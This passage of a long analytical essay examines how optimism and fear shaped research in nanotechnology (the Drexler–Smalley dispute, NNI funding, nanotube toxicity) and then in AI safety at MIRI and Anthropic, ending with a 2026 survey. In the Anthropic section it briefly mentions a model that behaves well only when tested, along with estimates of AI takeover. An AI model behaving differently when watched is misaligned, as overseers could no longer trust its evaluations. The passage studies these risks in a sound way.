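One of Drexler's examples shows how a machine might release an atom. The machine's tool holds a carbon atom on its tip by a double bond. The machine pushes the atom into a reactive spot on the object it is building, where the atom forms new bonds. It then twists the tool by 90 degrees, which breaks half of the double bond, and pulls the tool away, which breaks the other half and leaves the carbon atom behind. Drexler's ally Ralph Merkle and a colleague had studied such a reaction on a diamond surface with standard quantum-chemistry calculations, but they had not carried it out.

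Smalley answered that larger building blocks would need even more fingers, because each block has several atoms to control. He agreed that Drexler could do precise chemistry with something like an enzyme, but said that enzymes work only in water. He argued that a machine that depended on water could not make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon, and so could not build a laser or a radio. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. In his last letter, Smalley said that when a robot arm pushes two molecules together, they will usually react in the wrong way. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably.

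Smalley's argument about fingers fails against the design Drexler was defending, because Drexler's machines would not have to grip each atom. Smalley was also wrong that enzymes work only in water. The Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* cites research from 1984 showing that many enzymes work in organic solvents, and notes that some can even act on vapours. Drexler co-founded the institute and was its chairman at the time, so it is not a neutral source, but readers can check the enzyme research in the chemical literature.

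Smalley's doubt about the list of reactions was stronger. A factory would need many different reactions, and each would have to work almost every time. If one step in a million went wrong, an object that took a billion steps to build would contain about a thousand mistakes. Drexler had published detailed calculations suggesting much better reliability was possible. But he had no working device, and calculations alone could not show how many reactions would work as he expected.

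### Was Smalley afraid for the funding?

The Foresight Institute, which took Drexler's side, also claims that Smalley feared Joy's essay would threaten government support for the NNI, which funded his own research, and that he attacked molecular manufacturing to silence the concerns. He had a lot at stake. A profile in MIT Technology Review describes him as director of a new $33 million centre for nanoscale science at Rice.

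Smalley's own words partly support the claim. In his open letter, Drexler quoted Smalley as saying, "We should not let this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream scare us away from nanotechnology," and adding that the NNI should go forward. Drexler was Smalley's opponent and shortened the quotation, but Baum, deputy editor-in-chief of the magazine that published the exchange, also wrote that Smalley thought speculation about the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology.

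Smalley also worried that talk of self-replicating robots was frightening children. He had recently spoken to about 700 school students near Houston, who had written essays beforehand on why they were "nanogeeks". Nearly half of the 30 best essays assumed that such robots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. This suggests that he wanted more than to protect his grants, although it has no bearing on whether assemblers can work.

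The 1997 interview is evidence against the claim that Smalley objected because he feared for the budget. In it he described both the fat fingers and sticky fingers objections, before the NNI existed and more than two years before Joy's essay. He had just given the keynote at Foresight's conference, and he talked about Foresight's members with amusement and some affection.

But he was much less categorical in 1997, when he said that a robot's finger would need a catalyst or enzyme at the end, "and then I think you can do it". By 2001 his answer was "never". Joy's essay and the campaign for the NNI came between the two statements, so concern for funding may have made him more certain, or at least more willing to sound certain. Or he may have thought about the chemistry for longer, or simplified it for a popular magazine. The evidence suggests that he already had real doubts, and that the threat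 of a public scare probably affected how loudly and absolutely he expressed them.

### A change of wording in Congress

In April 2003 Christine Peterson, Foresight's president, told the House Science Committee that technical experts should study whether nanotechnology's larger possibilities were feasible. The bill the committee approved soon afterwards, the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, included such a study. Experts would identify the main barriers to molecular manufacturing and try to agree on whether it was possible. If it was, they would estimate when it might become commercial and recommend a research agenda. AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) reports that the House passed the bill in May, after a debate mostly about nanotechnology's possible effects on society.

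The final law, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), did not include that study. Congress instead asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. Chemists already knew that molecules could arrange themselves without a machine to position them, as water molecules do when they form ice.

Lobbying probably contributed to the change. According to The New Atlantis (2004), a magazine that sympathised with Drexler, an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance told a journalist that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the study. The alliance represented companies that made or planned ordinary nanotechnology products, such as stain-resistant trousers, and its president called Drexler's ideas "comic relief". These companies had little to gain from an official study that linked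 their business with robots that consume the biosphere, or from a shift of research money to a technology that might be decades away.

But if the lobbyists mainly wanted to keep frightening ideas out of the law, they largely failed. In the same Act, Congress ordered a study of responsible development that was to cover self-replicating machines, their release into the environment and defences against them. The House bill had contained a similar list that also mentioned the distribution of molecular manufacturing, but Congress dropped that item too. Congress therefore kept the study of the danger and dropped the feasibility study, which might have produced a research programme. This looks more like reluctance to endorse Drexler's agenda than fear of the subject. However, an official finding that molecular manufacturing was feasible would have made grey goo much more believable, so a nervous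 lobbyist might still have thought the feasibility study the greater threat.

### The 2006 review

The National Research Council committee decided to look beyond self-assembly and consider the broader question anyway. Its *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of its review of the NNI, describes experiments in which researchers controlled single atoms or bonds. One group used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, a very sharp probe that can image and move atoms, to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. Another removed chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface. Australian researchers then used that method to put single phosphorus atoms at selected places in silicon. These experiments showed that people could position some atoms precisely, but the methods were slow, difficult and far from ready for use in a factory.

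GiveWell, a group that advises donors, summarised the committee's verdict in its 2015 overview, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*. The committee did not identify specific flaws in Drexler's calculations, but it said no one could reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency that such systems might eventually reach. It recommended funding experiments that would connect the theory to real demonstrations.

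Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive in 2004, saying it had seen no peer-reviewed evidence that such machines were possible and no interest in them from mainstream science or industry. GiveWell notes that the relevant pages cited only the letters between Drexler and Smalley, one article co-written by Drexler, and the opinion of a Harvard chemist. A lack of interest is also weak evidence that the machines are impossible if scientists have been avoiding the subject because of its reputation.

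### Fear, doubt or competition for money?

Drexler thinks reputation was the main obstacle to research on molecular manufacturing. In his account, films and games spread sensational stories about "nanobots", and researchers who worked with particles and coatings found themselves associated with frightening machines they had no plans to build. They dismissed the idea as nonsense, and funders agreed. Molecular manufacturing became "a taboo subject for a decade" in the United States, he wrote, and the NNI's organisers took care to "spend not one dime" on it. The Foresight Institute adds that none of about two dozen presentations at the NNI's 2003 conference discussed it.

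Both sources favour more funding for the subject, and a taboo is a more flattering explanation for its neglect than a failure to persuade chemists. They are probably right about the lack of talks and grants, but that doesn't show the reason for it, since a programme committee that thought molecular manufacturing impossible would also have invited no speakers.

Events after the taboo weakened suggest that fear of embarrassment was not the main barrier to focused work. Drexler himself says that open rejection went out of fashion after his exchange with Smalley, and that young researchers then felt freer to discuss ambitious goals. In 2006 the National Research Council committee recommended experiments. But in 2015, when the NNI's budget was more than $1.5 billion, GiveWell found no focused research effort. Scientists were doing relevant work on DNA structures and scanning probes, but for other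 purposes.

Researchers disagreed about why progress was slow. Drexler told GiveWell that a lack of consensus about feasibility and methods was stalling it. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, thought the main reason was that the science is hard, though he accepted that ambitious and uncertain projects struggle to get funding. He estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly. That is $15 million a year, or about 1 per cent of the NNI's budget, so the NNI could probably have afforded it.

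Molecular manufacturing also did not fit normal funding well, so reviewers could reject a proposal for it without being swayed by hope or fear. Drexler said that uncoordinated science projects could never achieve it, because engineers would have to design the parts to work together. Most nanoscientists, however, were applying for separate grants to study particular materials. The National Research Council committee observed that Drexler's work fell outside both conventional science, which seeks new knowledge, and conventional engineering, which designs things that people can build more or less immediately.

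Doubts about feasibility and this poor fit seem to explain most of the long neglect. Fear of a public scare better explains why the rejection was so hostile between 2000 and 2003, and it may have contributed to the change in the law. Competition for money is hard to separate from these doubts and fears, because a chemist who believed that assemblers were impossible would resent both losing grants to research on them and having to reassure the public about them.

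### From grey goo to desktop factories

Worry about grey goo led to some research. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) estimated how fast runaway replicators could consume living things and how people might detect them. According to Freitas and Merkle's book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the same concern led the Foresight Institute to write safety guidelines. Nearly all of this work came from people who already took Drexler's ideas seriously.

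In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published an article arguing that molecular manufacturing did not need free-floating replicators. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a press release from the Institute of Physics, describes their alternative as small robot arms fixed inside a larger factory. The factory would be no more mobile than a desktop printer and would need purified raw materials, and an arm removed from it would be inert. Phoenix and Drexler still thought that runaway replicators were physically possible, but that making them would take a deliberate and difficult project. They thought the far greater danger was that such factories could make ordinary, non-replicating weapons in huge quantities.

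Drexler's public retreat was partly a response to the attacks, and he wrote that month that he wished he had chosen "a less appealingly alliterative term than 'grey goo'". But he had already described desktop factories in *Nanosystems*, his 1992 book, before most of the public had heard of nanotechnology. He gave efficiency as his reason for preferring them, since tiny robots that carry everything they need to copy themselves are complicated. The backlash therefore seems to have changed his emphasis more than his designs.

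Chemists have since made progress on parts of his goal, usually without using his name for it. The 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to three designers of molecular machines, and half of the 2024 prize went to David Baker for designing new proteins, which Drexler had long considered a promising route. In *Inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscopy for atomically precise fabrication* (2025), a team including researchers from the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies described using specially made molecules on a silicon surface to pull hydrogen atoms off a probe. The reaction depends on mechanical positioning, so it is a very simple case of what Drexler proposed. By late 2026 nobody had built a nanofactory, and Smalley's question about how many reactions would work reliably was still open.

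### Did optimism delay work on toxic particles?

While Drexler and Smalley argued about robots, companies were already selling products that contained nanoparticles. A material can behave differently as very small particles because more of its surface is exposed, and the particles may reach parts of the body that larger ones cannot. This danger was much less exotic than grey goo. If the NNI's leaders were as hopeful as they sounded in public, one might expect them to have neglected it.

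*Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), a report by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, concluded that most nanotechnologies posed no new risks, but that too little was known about loose nanoparticles and nanotubes. It recommended that regulators treat these as new chemicals, that factories and laboratories limit workers' exposure, and that people avoid releasing them into the environment as far as possible until more was known. It also proposed a dedicated British centre to research their effects, but the government declined to fund it.

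In the United States, safety research received a small but growing share of the NNI's budget. By the NNI's own count, research mainly about environmental, health and safety risks received about $38 million in 2006 (just under 3 per cent of the total) and about $75 million in 2009 (a little over 4 per cent). In the early 2010s the share was around 5 per cent. The 2006 figure was probably too high. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, examined the 119 projects behind it and found that 22 were not primarily about risk. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a think-tank programme in Washington that wanted more safety research, counted only $13 million of highly relevant work that year, or about 1 per cent.

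In the 2003 Act, Congress authorised about $810 million for five agencies for 2005, including $5.5 million, or 0.7 per cent, for the Environmental Protection Agency. That share understates the planned safety work, since other agencies could fund it too. The right share is also hard to determine. A toxicology study can cost far less than a new microscope facility, so 3 per cent of the money might pay for more than 3 per cent of the useful work.

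Carbon nanotubes are a clearer example of important tests coming late. They are thin cylinders of carbon, and some are long, stiff and durable, like asbestos fibres. In 1998, *Science* ran a news article about whether they might be "the next asbestos". Ten years later, Poland, Duffin and colleagues (2008) tested the comparison directly in *Carbon nanotubes introduced into the abdominal cavity of mice show asbestos-like pathogenicity in a pilot study*. They injected long nanotubes, short or tangled nanotubes, or asbestos into the abdomens of mice. The abdomen has a lining similar to the one around the lungs, where asbestos can cause a cancer called mesothelioma. Within a week, long nanotubes had caused inflammation and scar-like lesions resembling those from long asbestos fibres, while short and tangled ones had not.

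The study gave manufacturers a practical reason to avoid long, straight fibres. It lasted only seven days, so it did not show that nanotubes cause cancer, and it did not show that inhaled nanotubes would reach the lining of the lungs. Someone could have done a similar experiment years earlier. Toxicologists had already done some work on nanotubes, and in 2004 two groups reported finding lesions after putting them into the lungs of rodents. Some of the delay may have been technical, because the nanotubes in early batches varied in length and contained metal impurities, which made results hard to interpret.

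Optimism does not seem to have kept nanoscientists from noticing the risks. *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 363 leading American nanotechnology researchers and 1,015 members of the public. More than 30 per cent of the researchers were concerned about risks to human health, compared with about 20 per cent of the public. Twenty per cent of the researchers and 15 per cent of the public were concerned about new kinds of pollution. The public worried more than the researchers did about lost privacy, lost jobs and an arms race.

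The researchers were concerned about toxicity but still more optimistic than the public about the benefits of nanotechnology. The survey came after years of discussion about nanoparticle safety, so researchers might have been less concerned in 2000. But it does show that many people in a hopeful field can worry about a specific problem while only a few per cent of the field's budget goes to it. Most of the researchers were chemists, physicists and engineers, who could not easily switch to toxicology even if they wanted someone to do it.

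### Money from fear of a backlash

Supporters who had high hopes for the field could also have a reason to fund safety research, if they feared losing public trust. In September 2000, five months after Joy's essay, the NNI's organisers held a workshop on the effects of nanotechnology on society. In the resulting volume, Tenner's *Nanotechnology and unintended consequences* (2001) remarked on a new "note of alarm among the leaders of change". In 2001 the National Science Foundation started a centre at Rice, Smalley's university, to study the environmental and biological effects of nanomaterials.

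Its director, the chemist Vicki Colvin, spoke at the same House hearing as Peterson in April 2003. She warned that concerns about a new technology can quickly turn the public's "wow" into "yuck", as had happened with genetically modified crops. She thought those crops had suffered because there was too little public data about their safety, good or bad, and she wanted safety data on nanotechnology to be collected early. By the following month, according to SpaceNews, Representative Brad Sherman had amended the House bill to make clear that research on social and ethical concerns included environmental effects. The final Act also required environmental research.

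Companies sometimes made the same argument. In 2005 the heads of the chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense jointly called for more federal spending on nanotechnology safety, and said that examining risks early was good business. Like the NanoBusiness Alliance, DuPont wanted to protect the market for nanotechnology. But the alliance had tried to remove a study of molecular manufacturing, while DuPont asked for more studies of particles. Firms could use toxicity tests on particles to decide which products to change, whereas a study of assemblers would have had little relevance to anything they sold.

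Fear of grey goo may even have helped the work on toxicity. In April 2003, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology, and some linked his concerns to grey goo. That June, the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for their report. The academies wrote little about grey goo and much more about nanoparticles. A government advisory body had already recommended in January that the risks of nanotechnology be examined, so the scare was not the only cause of the report, but it made the question harder for ministers to postpone.

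Fear of a backlash can lead a programme to fund ethics centres and public meetings instead of toxicology. These may be worthwhile, but they cannot establish whether a nanotube harms the lungs. The best sign that money did reach toxicologists is that the safety share of the NNI's budget rose by about half between 2006 and 2009. The mouse study can't have started that rise, because it appeared in May 2008, when that year's increase was already in place. Other toxicity results, pressure from Congress and campaigners, and a wish to avoid the fate of genetically modified crops all came earlier, and the budget figures don't show how much each contributed.

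## Do AI safety organisations change their research when their leaders grow more or less hopeful?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has worked on smarter-than-human AI for longer than almost any other organisation. It began in 2000 by trying to build such an AI, and now campaigns for governments to stop anyone from building one. Its leaders published their reasons for each change of direction and often mentioned how they felt. Few research organisations have left such a full record, though it consists of the leaders' own accounts, some written years later.

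### Outracing nanotechnology

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI (2024), they wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. They were also in a hurry because of nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky (1999) called the technology most likely to wipe out the human race in *The Plan to Singularity*. He wanted a self-improving AI by 2010, preferably by 2005, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology.

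Yudkowsky was hopeful about AI but not about the future overall. A satirical post, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, quotes a 1999 message in which he gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it". It also quotes the institute's website from October 2000, which predicted that the institute would build a friendly AI that surpassed humans around 2008 or 2010. The founding agenda therefore came from his pessimism about nanotechnology and his optimism about AI.

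Yudkowsky recalls in *Raised in Technophilia* (2008) that as a boy he saw scientists and engineers as the good side in a long fight with people who feared progress. Around 1997 or 1998 he realised that nanotechnology could cause human extinction, and concluded that he had missed this because he was "too emotionally attached to the benefits". But he still intended to develop AI at full speed, "but now, with a different reason".

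Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described how to design a benevolent AI. He knew that AI might be dangerous but still planned to start building it. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he writes that he "didn't emotionally believe in the possibility of failure". In late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw that they would have been disastrous if anyone had managed to carry them out. He gave up the plan to start building and began to work out what he did not know. MIRI dates its turn to the alignment problem to about 2003.

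If Yudkowsky is right about himself, he had accepted the forecast for some time but acted on it only once it felt real, which would be good evidence that feeling mattered. But his technical views changed at the same time. He says a new insight into optimisation showed him the flaw in his old proposals, and a calm person with the same insight would presumably have dropped them too. He also mentions status, because AI researchers respect people who are ready to write code and dismiss those who admit they are not. He wrote both essays about six years later, as lessons in clear thinking, so he may have made the story neater than the events were.

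### Excited mathematicians

From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mostly tried to build communities of people interested in careful reasoning and risks to human survival. MIRI (2013) then announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of friendly AI. One of its leaders explained the change in Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). He said MIRI needed to make technical progress "since no one else will", and that he expected some insights about strategy to come only from doing the technical work. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) said the institute would leave most outreach to groups at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT.

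These are ordinary reasons for choosing a neglected problem, and none requires a change of mood. The mood was still cheerful. The executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, called the transition "a thrill". In *Greetings from The Executive Director* (2013), he reported that the Fields Medallist Timothy Gowers had read and commented on MIRI's first result within hours of its release. But this excitement came after the decision and partly because of it.

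The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) carried on with its theoretical work while Nate Soares, who became its executive director in 2015, grew more hopeful and then less so. In 2014 he reportedly thought there was only a 5 per cent chance that people would build adequate safeguards into advanced AI. He raised his estimate of humanity's chances to 10 per cent or more after a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where he was impressed by how cooperative some important people seemed. He later lowered it again, partly because the political situation had worsened.

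### Haste and secrecy

MIRI's next change followed a revised forecast. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) said that senior staff now thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, would probably arrive sooner than they had believed. MIRI began a new programme that needed software engineers as well as mathematicians. One aim was to replace gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks through many small adjustments, with a method whose results people could understand and direct from the start.

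In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) gave several reasons for the programme: colleagues had had promising ideas, engineers could now contribute to the research, and MIRI had more money. He also wrote that "haste is essential" and that many staff were "somewhat alarmed" by the speed of progress in machine learning. But most of his emotional language was happy. He was excited about the research, thought success in time "very possible", and said that nobody involved expected the work to die soon. MIRI's staff seem to have been both alarmed and excited, like the molecular biologists of the 1970s.

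Soares also described how worry affected which ideas people had. MIRI's researchers feared that a discovery about alignment might help someone else build dangerous AI. Many of them would "flinch away from having insights" unless they had first thought through the consequences, which they usually had not done because it took so much effort. They said they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Partly for this reason, MIRI stopped publishing most of its research by default. Soares accepted that this would make it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism.

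This testimony is more direct than most about feelings in science, because the researchers were comparing two settings they had experienced themselves. But the settings differed in other ways. Soares thought people also save a lot of mental effort when they stop wondering how their work will look to outsiders. MIRI later suggested that retreats are productive partly because they are short and unusual.

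### Did gloom end the research?

By December 2019, MIRI was claiming "steady progress" on the new programme but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later it scaled the programme back. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory.

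The order of events suggests that poor results caused the leaders of this MIRI programme to lose hope in it. They were enthusiastic in 2018, disappointed in 2019 and ready to give up in 2020. They were not short of money, since donors had given more than $6 million that year and MIRI decided not to hold a formal winter fundraiser.

MIRI's leaders may have abandoned their favourite project, the 2017 programme, in a year when daily life at the institute had improved. Many of the researchers had moved to fairly rural areas during the pandemic, and MIRI reported "surprisingly large benefits" from living quietly near colleagues. Staff felt the new arrangements helped them test ideas and change direction faster, and gave the move away from the 2017 programme as the biggest example.

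However, pessimism about the wider situation affected how MIRI's staff judged the results. Soares wrote that they had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard they thought alignment was. If they had not concluded in 2017 that AGI could arrive sooner than they had thought, they might have continued despite the same results. But that forecast would have given them the same reason to stop even if they had been more hopeful.

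MIRI continued its research at this point, letting some people try to rescue the old programme and moving others to new experiments. An employee commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) called an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet", even though it had produced essentially nothing.

### Death with dignity

Yudkowsky's public forecasts became bleaker as these efforts failed. In late 2021 he wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. On 1 April 2022 he published a post announcing a new MIRI strategy, "Death with Dignity". The title was partly an April Fool's joke, but the forecast was serious. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, summarises his argument that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plausible plan. According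 to the reply, he concludes that people should try to maximise the log odds of survival and think of this as dying with dignity.

The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Raising the chance from 1 to 2 per cent roughly doubles the odds, as does raising it from 33 to 50 per cent. A researcher who measures success by the logarithm of the odds values these two improvements about equally, and by this measure can achieve something worthwhile even when they expect to fail.

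In the post, Yudkowsky also recommended an attitude that would let people keep working despite his forecast. He had found that he could stay motivated by trying to improve the odds a little, without becoming attached to the idea that humanity would probably survive. MIRI did not require its researchers to adopt this attitude or share the forecast. In a survey a year earlier, five of them had given estimates of the chance of AI going badly wrong that ranged from 66 to 98 per cent.

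MIRI made policy and communications its main work in 2023, a year after the post. It explained that its leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. But they had become more hopeful about persuading people. In March 2023 *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited web page for a week. The heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. US Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

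MIRI's leaders shifted from research to policy work when they saw "a glimmer of hope" in politics. If despair alone had driven the change, they would probably have made it in 2022. They still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but they considered every other plan even less likely to. The change therefore depended on how they compared their options, and their overall level of gloom would not have predicted it. One staff member dissented in a footnote, accepting the short-term case for policy work but holding that MIRI had more to contribute through research in the longer run.

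MIRI now wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Failing that, it wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous projects later. It still does some alignment research, and has set up a team to study the technical side of governance. *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) confirmed the new priorities. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public.

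### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, tried to choose its research without committing to either optimism or pessimism. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that nobody could yet predict how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, and described three possibilities.

In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are already largely good enough, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model to give answers they prefer. The main dangers would be misuse, lost jobs and shifts in political power, and Anthropic might move more of its effort to helping policymakers. In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it, so Anthropic's job would be to develop and spread safe training methods. In the pessimistic scenario, the problem is essentially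 unsolvable. Anthropic would gather evidence that safety methods do not work and "sound the alarm", so that governments and others could stop the development of dangerous systems.

Anthropic called its response a portfolio approach. It would concentrate on work that could help in the intermediate scenario, where it thought research would make the most difference, while also trying to find out which scenario was true. Such a portfolio might not change much with its leaders' mood. Suppose they give the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and think that a year of research on training methods is worth 1 unit in the first, 10 in the second and 1 in the third. The intermediate scenario then contributes 4 of the 4.6 units of expected value. If the leaders become much more hopeful and change the probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the intermediate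 scenario still contributes 3 of the 3.7 units.

Some of the work is meant to be useful whatever happens. One example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network is computing by examining its internal parts. Anthropic pointed out that a model that passes even very difficult safety tests may be safe, or may only have learned to behave well when tested. Those possibilities belong to very different scenarios, and Anthropic hoped that researchers could use interpretability to tell them apart.

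A company with a research portfolio that includes both interpretability and training methods must still decide whether to train the most advanced models. Anthropic chose to train them. Critics argue that by selling increasingly capable models, it has since acted as though it had ruled out the pessimistic scenario. It advertised Claude Opus 5, for instance, as "a step change improvement" for AI agents that work on long tasks. MIRI, which believes that rushing ahead will very probably cause human extinction, wants governments to stop all such companies.

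Anthropic had answered part of this criticism in advance. It argued that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that the world will need convincing evidence if such models turn out to be dangerous. It also said it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and withheld it from the public until the gap between Claude and released models had narrowed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered differently in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about how AI might cure diseases and reduce poverty. He wrote that he concentrated on the risks because they were what stood between humanity and a very good future.

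These replies show that an optimist and a worried realist could both run the company as Anthropic's leaders have, but not that the leaders would stop if the evidence turned against them. Anthropic said that signs of a pessimistic scenario might be "sudden and hard to spot", and that it should assume it might be in one until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Anthropic did not say in the essay how much evidence would be sufficient. It also earns money from its models, which gives it a reason to find the hopeful scenarios believable whatever its leaders feel. It acknowledged a related problem, that its belief in rapid progress might be "biased by our work on AI development".

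Nearly all the emotional language in the essay is about methods. Anthropic was "most optimistic" about experiments and "most excited" about certain lines of research, which here means little more than that it thought the work was promising. It gave no probabilities for the three scenarios, so outsiders cannot compare numbers to tell whether its leaders have become more hopeful since 2023.

### A more hopeful founder

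Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and knew MIRI's researchers well, made more hopeful forecasts than Yudkowsky. In April 2023 he estimated a 22 per cent chance that AI systems would take control from humanity, a figure most people would still find frightening.

Christiano thought developers might well build very powerful AI with methods similar to existing ones, so he looked for ways to make those methods safe. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which looked better. The robot learned from about 900 comparisons. Developers later applied this idea to language models, and Anthropic counted the resulting human feedback method among its existing safety techniques. Anthropic thinks this work was safety research, but noted that people in AI safety still argue about that because it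 also made the models more valuable.

MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentioned a post explaining why its researchers and Christiano were pursuing different research directions. The difference was largely technical. Soares thought that an AGI built on the same principles as current systems would be too opaque to align in practice, so MIRI was looking for a replacement for gradient descent. He still called Christiano a "top-tier researcher" who was working directly on the central problem.

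This technical disagreement can explain both the forecasts and the agendas. People who think ordinary neural networks can be made safe have reason to be hopeful and to work on them, while those who think they can't have reason to be gloomy and to look for something else, so neither agenda is good evidence of temperament. Christiano's later career also makes it harder to link hope with practical work. In 2021 he left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center to work on theory. One of its first problems was how to get an AI to report information it has when people cannot check the answer. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

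### Does fear make the work worse?

Some members of the community around MIRI have argued that fear damages research on AI risk even if the danger is real. In July 2022 Anna Salamon, who had been president of the Center for Applied Rationality and a MIRI board member, published an essay called *What should you change in response to an "emergency"? And AI risk*. She had met people who were putting parts of their normal lives on hold because they considered AI an emergency. Salamon argued that this makes sense when the emergency will be over soon and people know what to do, as in a house fire, but that people who neglect sleep, friends and free time for years become less able to work. She thought this neglect was especially harmful when nobody knows how to solve the problem, because new ideas often come from curiosity with no immediate purpose.

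Valentine, who had helped found the same centre, went further in *Here's the exit* that November. He argued that many people were using thoughts about AI catastrophe to avoid painful feelings that came from somewhere else. In his view, a body on high alert about something that will not happen within minutes is responding to the wrong thing. He advised them to calm down before deciding what to do about AI.

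Some readers objected that Valentine was diagnosing people instead of answering their arguments. This is a fair objection to any claim that the danger is imaginary, because a frightened person can be right about the probability of catastrophe. The objection is weaker against the claim that frightened people choose worse projects. Salamon's essay is easier to defend because she accepted that AI was dangerous and asked only how people should work on it. Neither essay contains evidence that calmer researchers made better choices. The closest thing to it is MIRI's experience with closed retreats and psychologists' finding that fear and anxiety were associated with less flexible thinking.

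In his 2015 essay *Detach the grim-o-meter*, Soares argued that people do not have to feel as grim as they believe the world to be. If he followed his own advice, his feelings would be a poor guide to his forecasts.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* replied to Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity". It accepted for the sake of argument that the chances were poor and that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but objected that Yudkowsky's phrase sounded "demotivating and depressing". It proposed looking for the AI equivalent of "outs", the cards that could still win the game for a losing player. One reader of Yudkowsky's post was moved to tears and asked for help with the psychological burden. Another realised that the experts had no plan and decided to start working on alignment.

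## Does outlook predict which research AI safety researchers favour?

MIRI and Anthropic are only two organisations, and a few people decide what each works on. Surveys cover more people, including many who disagree with each other. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees for their forecasts and priorities. Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers.

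Attendees' median estimate of the chance that humanity would die out or be permanently disempowered before 2100 was 25 per cent, though individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. Attendees also gave the year by which they thought AGI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving, and the median answer was 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

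### Expecting AGI sooner or later

The attendees rated how much more or less their community should do about each of several dangers, from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". Human takeover with the help of AI, such as a permanent dictatorship, averaged +0.78. Takeover by misaligned AI, the fear that started much of AI safety, averaged −0.14. But attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards doing more about misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards doing less.

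Forecasts alone can explain this difference, and the organisers did not ask how anyone felt. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 may think later researchers will do the work better because they will have more advanced systems to study. Forecasts alone could also explain why a founder drops ten-year projects when catastrophe seems near.

The comparison is also rough. A quarter of the attendees named 2031 or earlier and the median was 2033, so the group that expected AGI by 2032 had between 15 and 29 members. The question was also open to interpretation. Some attendees may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one danger meant less for another, while others may have voted for more of everything. One attendee explained that their answers mainly reflected which problems seemed most neglected. If someone answered that way, a low score for misaligned AI might mean only that they thought plenty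 of people already worked on it.

People who want more effort on misaligned AI also don't necessarily want more research. When asked to choose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources, attendees most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy. Only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. An attendee who expected AGI in 2029 may have wanted more lobbying about misaligned AI but not more experiments on it.

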